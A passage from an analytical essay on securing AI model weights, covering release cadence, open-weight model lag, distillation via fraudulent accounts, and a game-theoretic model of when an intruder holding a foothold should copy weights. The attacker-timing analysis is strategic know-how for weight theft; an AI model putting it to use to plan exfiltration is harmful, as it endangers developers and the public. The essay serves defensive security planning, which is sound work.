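Two well-timed resets a year do slightly better than 52 resets at arbitrary times. The right timing depends on when the new weights first reach the developer's servers, which may be months before the public release.

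### How quickly the best model changes

New models in 2026 have come out less than six months apart. The day counts in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) imply that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, 84 days later. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November, after another 69 days. At that pace, an attacker with two footholds a year would have the current best model about 18% of the time.

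OpenAI has been faster still. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, OpenAI released five new versions after GPT-5 in the 259 days up to and including the release of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, or about one every 52 days. But not every new version lowers the value of a stolen copy. On Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, GPT-5.1 did no better than GPT-5, and GPT-5.4 gained only a quarter of a point on the version before it. If we count a release only once the score has risen by at least two points, the average interval is 86 days and the attacker's share is about 20%. This count is rough because the margins of error on the scores are wider than two points.

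A stolen copy can also stop being the best model when a competitor releases a better one. In late October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch's index (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). By 3 December, Fable 5.2 led a different index, the one Raschka uses. A thief who always wants the world's best model therefore has to keep changing targets, and a foothold at one developer doesn't help them break into the next.

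### How soon a similar model is free

Many thieves would settle for less than the best model, so a stolen one keeps some value for them as long as it beats the free open-weight models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two Chinese open-weight models, can do many of the coding tasks that brought in Anthropic's revenue.

The best open-weight models trail closed models by roughly three to ten months, depending on the measure. Raschka found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model on 3 December, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 177 days for Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model. Epoch AI put the average lag at four months in May, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

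Hacking ability seems to take a little longer to reach open-weight models. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. By October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put a newer open model six to seven months behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to a February model in hacking but only to one from the previous December overall.

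These figures may be too short. *How far behind are open models?* finds that, across 17 tests, open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't train for. All of these estimates also start from the release date, so a thief who steals a model before its release gets a longer lead than they suggest.

Let $D$ be the time from a model's release until an open-weight model matches it. At a random moment, the oldest model that is still ahead came out between $D-G$ and $D$ ago, and any foothold since then has given the attacker a copy that is still ahead too. If $D\ge G$, the attacker holds something better than the free models for a fraction

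$$1-\frac{e^{-\nu(D-G)}-e^{-\nu D}}{\nu G}$$

of the time. When $D=G$, this is the earlier formula. With two footholds a year and a new model every two and a half months, it gives:

| Lag of open-weight models | Time the attacker holds something better |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 25% |
| 4 months | 36% |
| 6 months | 54% |
| 10 months | 77% |

Releasing models faster doesn't reduce the share of time the attacker is ahead of the free models. If the developer doubled its pace and the lag stayed at six months, that share would rise from 54% to 59%, because each stolen copy would be newer. The attacker would hold the best model less often, 10% of the time instead of 18%. The lead over free models ends when somebody else publishes an open-weight model as good as the stolen one, and the developer has little control over that.

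Anthropic argues that if the US and its allies act against distillation and the evasion of chip export controls, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and if these measures also held open-weight models back, each stolen copy would stay valuable for longer. If open-weight models lagged by 18 months, an attacker who gained two footholds a year would stay ahead of them 94% of the time. A country that widens its lead therefore needs better weight security.

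### Catching up without a foothold

Distillation can close part of the gap without a break-in. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, with MiniMax responsible for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. This is the best evidence that a copier who wants to keep up must return for each generation, although MiniMax was collecting answers rather than weights.

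Resetting servers has no effect on a customer with a fraudulent account. The developer can close the account, but one network that resold access ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and replaced those that Anthropic banned.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation lets a developer match a leading model with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less, though it acknowledges that the evidence is patchy. Small models also gain only part of a large model's abilities. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 72% on a set of hard science questions, while a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62% and one with 1.5 billion scored 34%.

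US officials differ in emphasis on how far Chinese companies depend on distillation. CyberScoop reported that the three security agencies that warned about distillation called it "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy. The White House official Michael Kratsios argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up over time.

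A foothold has the greatest advantage over an account when the model is unreleased, because an attacker can't distill a model that the account can't query.

### Copy now, or wait for something better?

An intruder who reaches the weights may get only one chance to copy them. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a fictional scenario of the near future, puts China's leaders in this position. They believe their hackers can steal an American company's weights, but perhaps only once, because the company will notice and improve its security. They can take the current model now, or wait for a more advanced one and risk that better security shuts them out in the meantime.

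The political scientist Robert Axelrod and the psychologist Rumen Iliev had already worked out the mathematics of such a choice. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, consider an attacker with a hidden way into a target's computers, who must decide when the stakes are high enough to use it. Two probabilities describe this resource:

- *Stealth*, $S$, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker uses it now.
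- *Persistence*, $P$, is the probability that it will still work in the next period if the attacker leaves it unused.

The attacker knows today's stakes but only the probability distribution of future ones, and so picks a threshold and acts when the stakes reach it. Let $p$ be the chance that they do in any one period, $g$ the average gain when they do, and $w$ the value today of a dollar in the next period. The resource is then worth

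$$V=\frac{p\,g}{1-wP+p\,w(P-S)}.$$

In their example, a die roll sets the stakes each year, $w$ is 0.9, and using the resource halves its chance of survival. If Persistence is 10%, the attacker should act on any roll, since the resource will probably be gone next year anyway. At 80% the attacker should wait for a three or higher, and at 100% for a four or higher. Greater Stealth lowers the threshold, because an attacker who can probably use the resource again has little reason to save it.

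For model weights, the resource is a foothold and the stakes are the value of the model that the intruder could copy. These stakes are less random than a die, because the intruder can expect the next model to be better. Suppose a copy of the current model is worth $v_1$ to the intruder and a copy of the next one $v_2$, both in today's money. Copying now earns $v_1$ and leaves a chance $S$ of copying the next model too, while waiting earns $v_2$ with probability $P$. The intruder should copy now if

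$$v_1>(P-S)\,v_2.$$

Suppose the next model is worth three times as much, with Persistence $P=0.8$ and Stealth $S=0.2$. Waiting earns the intruder $2.4v_1$ on average and copying now earns $1.6v_1$, so the intruder waits. If the developer schedules a reset before the next release that removes nine in ten footholds, $P$ falls to 0.08 and $S$ to 0.02. Copying now then becomes the better choice, earning about $1.06v_1$ on average.

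In this example the reset cuts the thief's expected gain by more than half, but it raises the chance that the thief ends up with a copy of some model from 80% to 100%. The reset is worthwhile if the harm depends on how advanced the stolen model is, but not if the current model is already dangerous enough, because an intruder who waited might have lost the foothold before copying anything.

Resets can prompt an earlier theft when they come more often than new models but leave enough time to finish a copy. If copying takes 10 days and a new model appears every 77, monthly resets push the intruder to copy straight away, and the copy may well succeed. Resets every nine days create the same pressure but don't leave enough time to finish. The case for resetting at intervals shorter than the copying time is therefore stronger against an intruder who would otherwise have waited.

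Monitoring for large transfers lowers Stealth, which gives the intruder a reason to save the foothold for a better model. A developer that relies on monitoring alone should therefore expect intruders to stay quiet until a major release, and should search for them before it.

Waiting also makes less sense when other people may find the same flaw. Axelrod and Iliev argue that a busier market in zero-days lowers Persistence, because someone may rediscover a flaw and sell it to the target. AI tools that find a dozen possible zero-days in a month should have the same effect and make thieves act sooner. A criminal who can sell any good model has little reason to wait, because when the stakes are constant, the best policy is to use the resource as soon and for as long as possible.

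### What a better model does not take back

A stolen model that can help someone break into a hospital's computers can still do so after the developer releases a better one. Releasing a new generation therefore doesn't give the developer back any control over misuse. AISI calls the risk from publishing such a model's weights "persistent and irreversible", and theft by someone willing to misuse or publish them creates the same risk.

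But the theft adds to that risk only while open-weight models lag behind the stolen one. Once a free model has the same abilities, anyone can misuse them without stealing anything, and this is already happening with hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, includes a test in which GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about \$1,000 each.

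The theft mainly makes the danger arrive sooner. AISI treats the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to find and fix weaknesses using the best closed models. If open models would take six months to match a new model and a thief copies it after one month, defenders lose five of their six months. This loss matters most where preparation helps, as in software, where companies can fix flaws in that time. Six months may do little to improve how well a country could cope with an engineered disease.

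A stolen model can also help its thief build the next one. In *AI 2027*, a stolen model could speed up China's research by nearly 50%. The scenario counts better algorithms as about half of AI progress, so six months with the model would gain the thief roughly a month and a half of extra AI progress. The thief keeps that gain after the copy becomes obsolete, much as the attacker in FlipLeakage keeps a fraction of the resource after each reset. The thief can also distil the stolen model without using accounts that the developer could close.

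Such a thief still needs chips to run the experiments. Epoch AI considers computing power the biggest factor in who can compete at the frontier, and expects the companies with the most of it to gain the most from using AI in their own research. A thief with less computing power may therefore fall further behind even while running the same model. With the 37% control share from the first example, the thief would gain about one extra month of progress a year, counting only the time when its copy is the current best.
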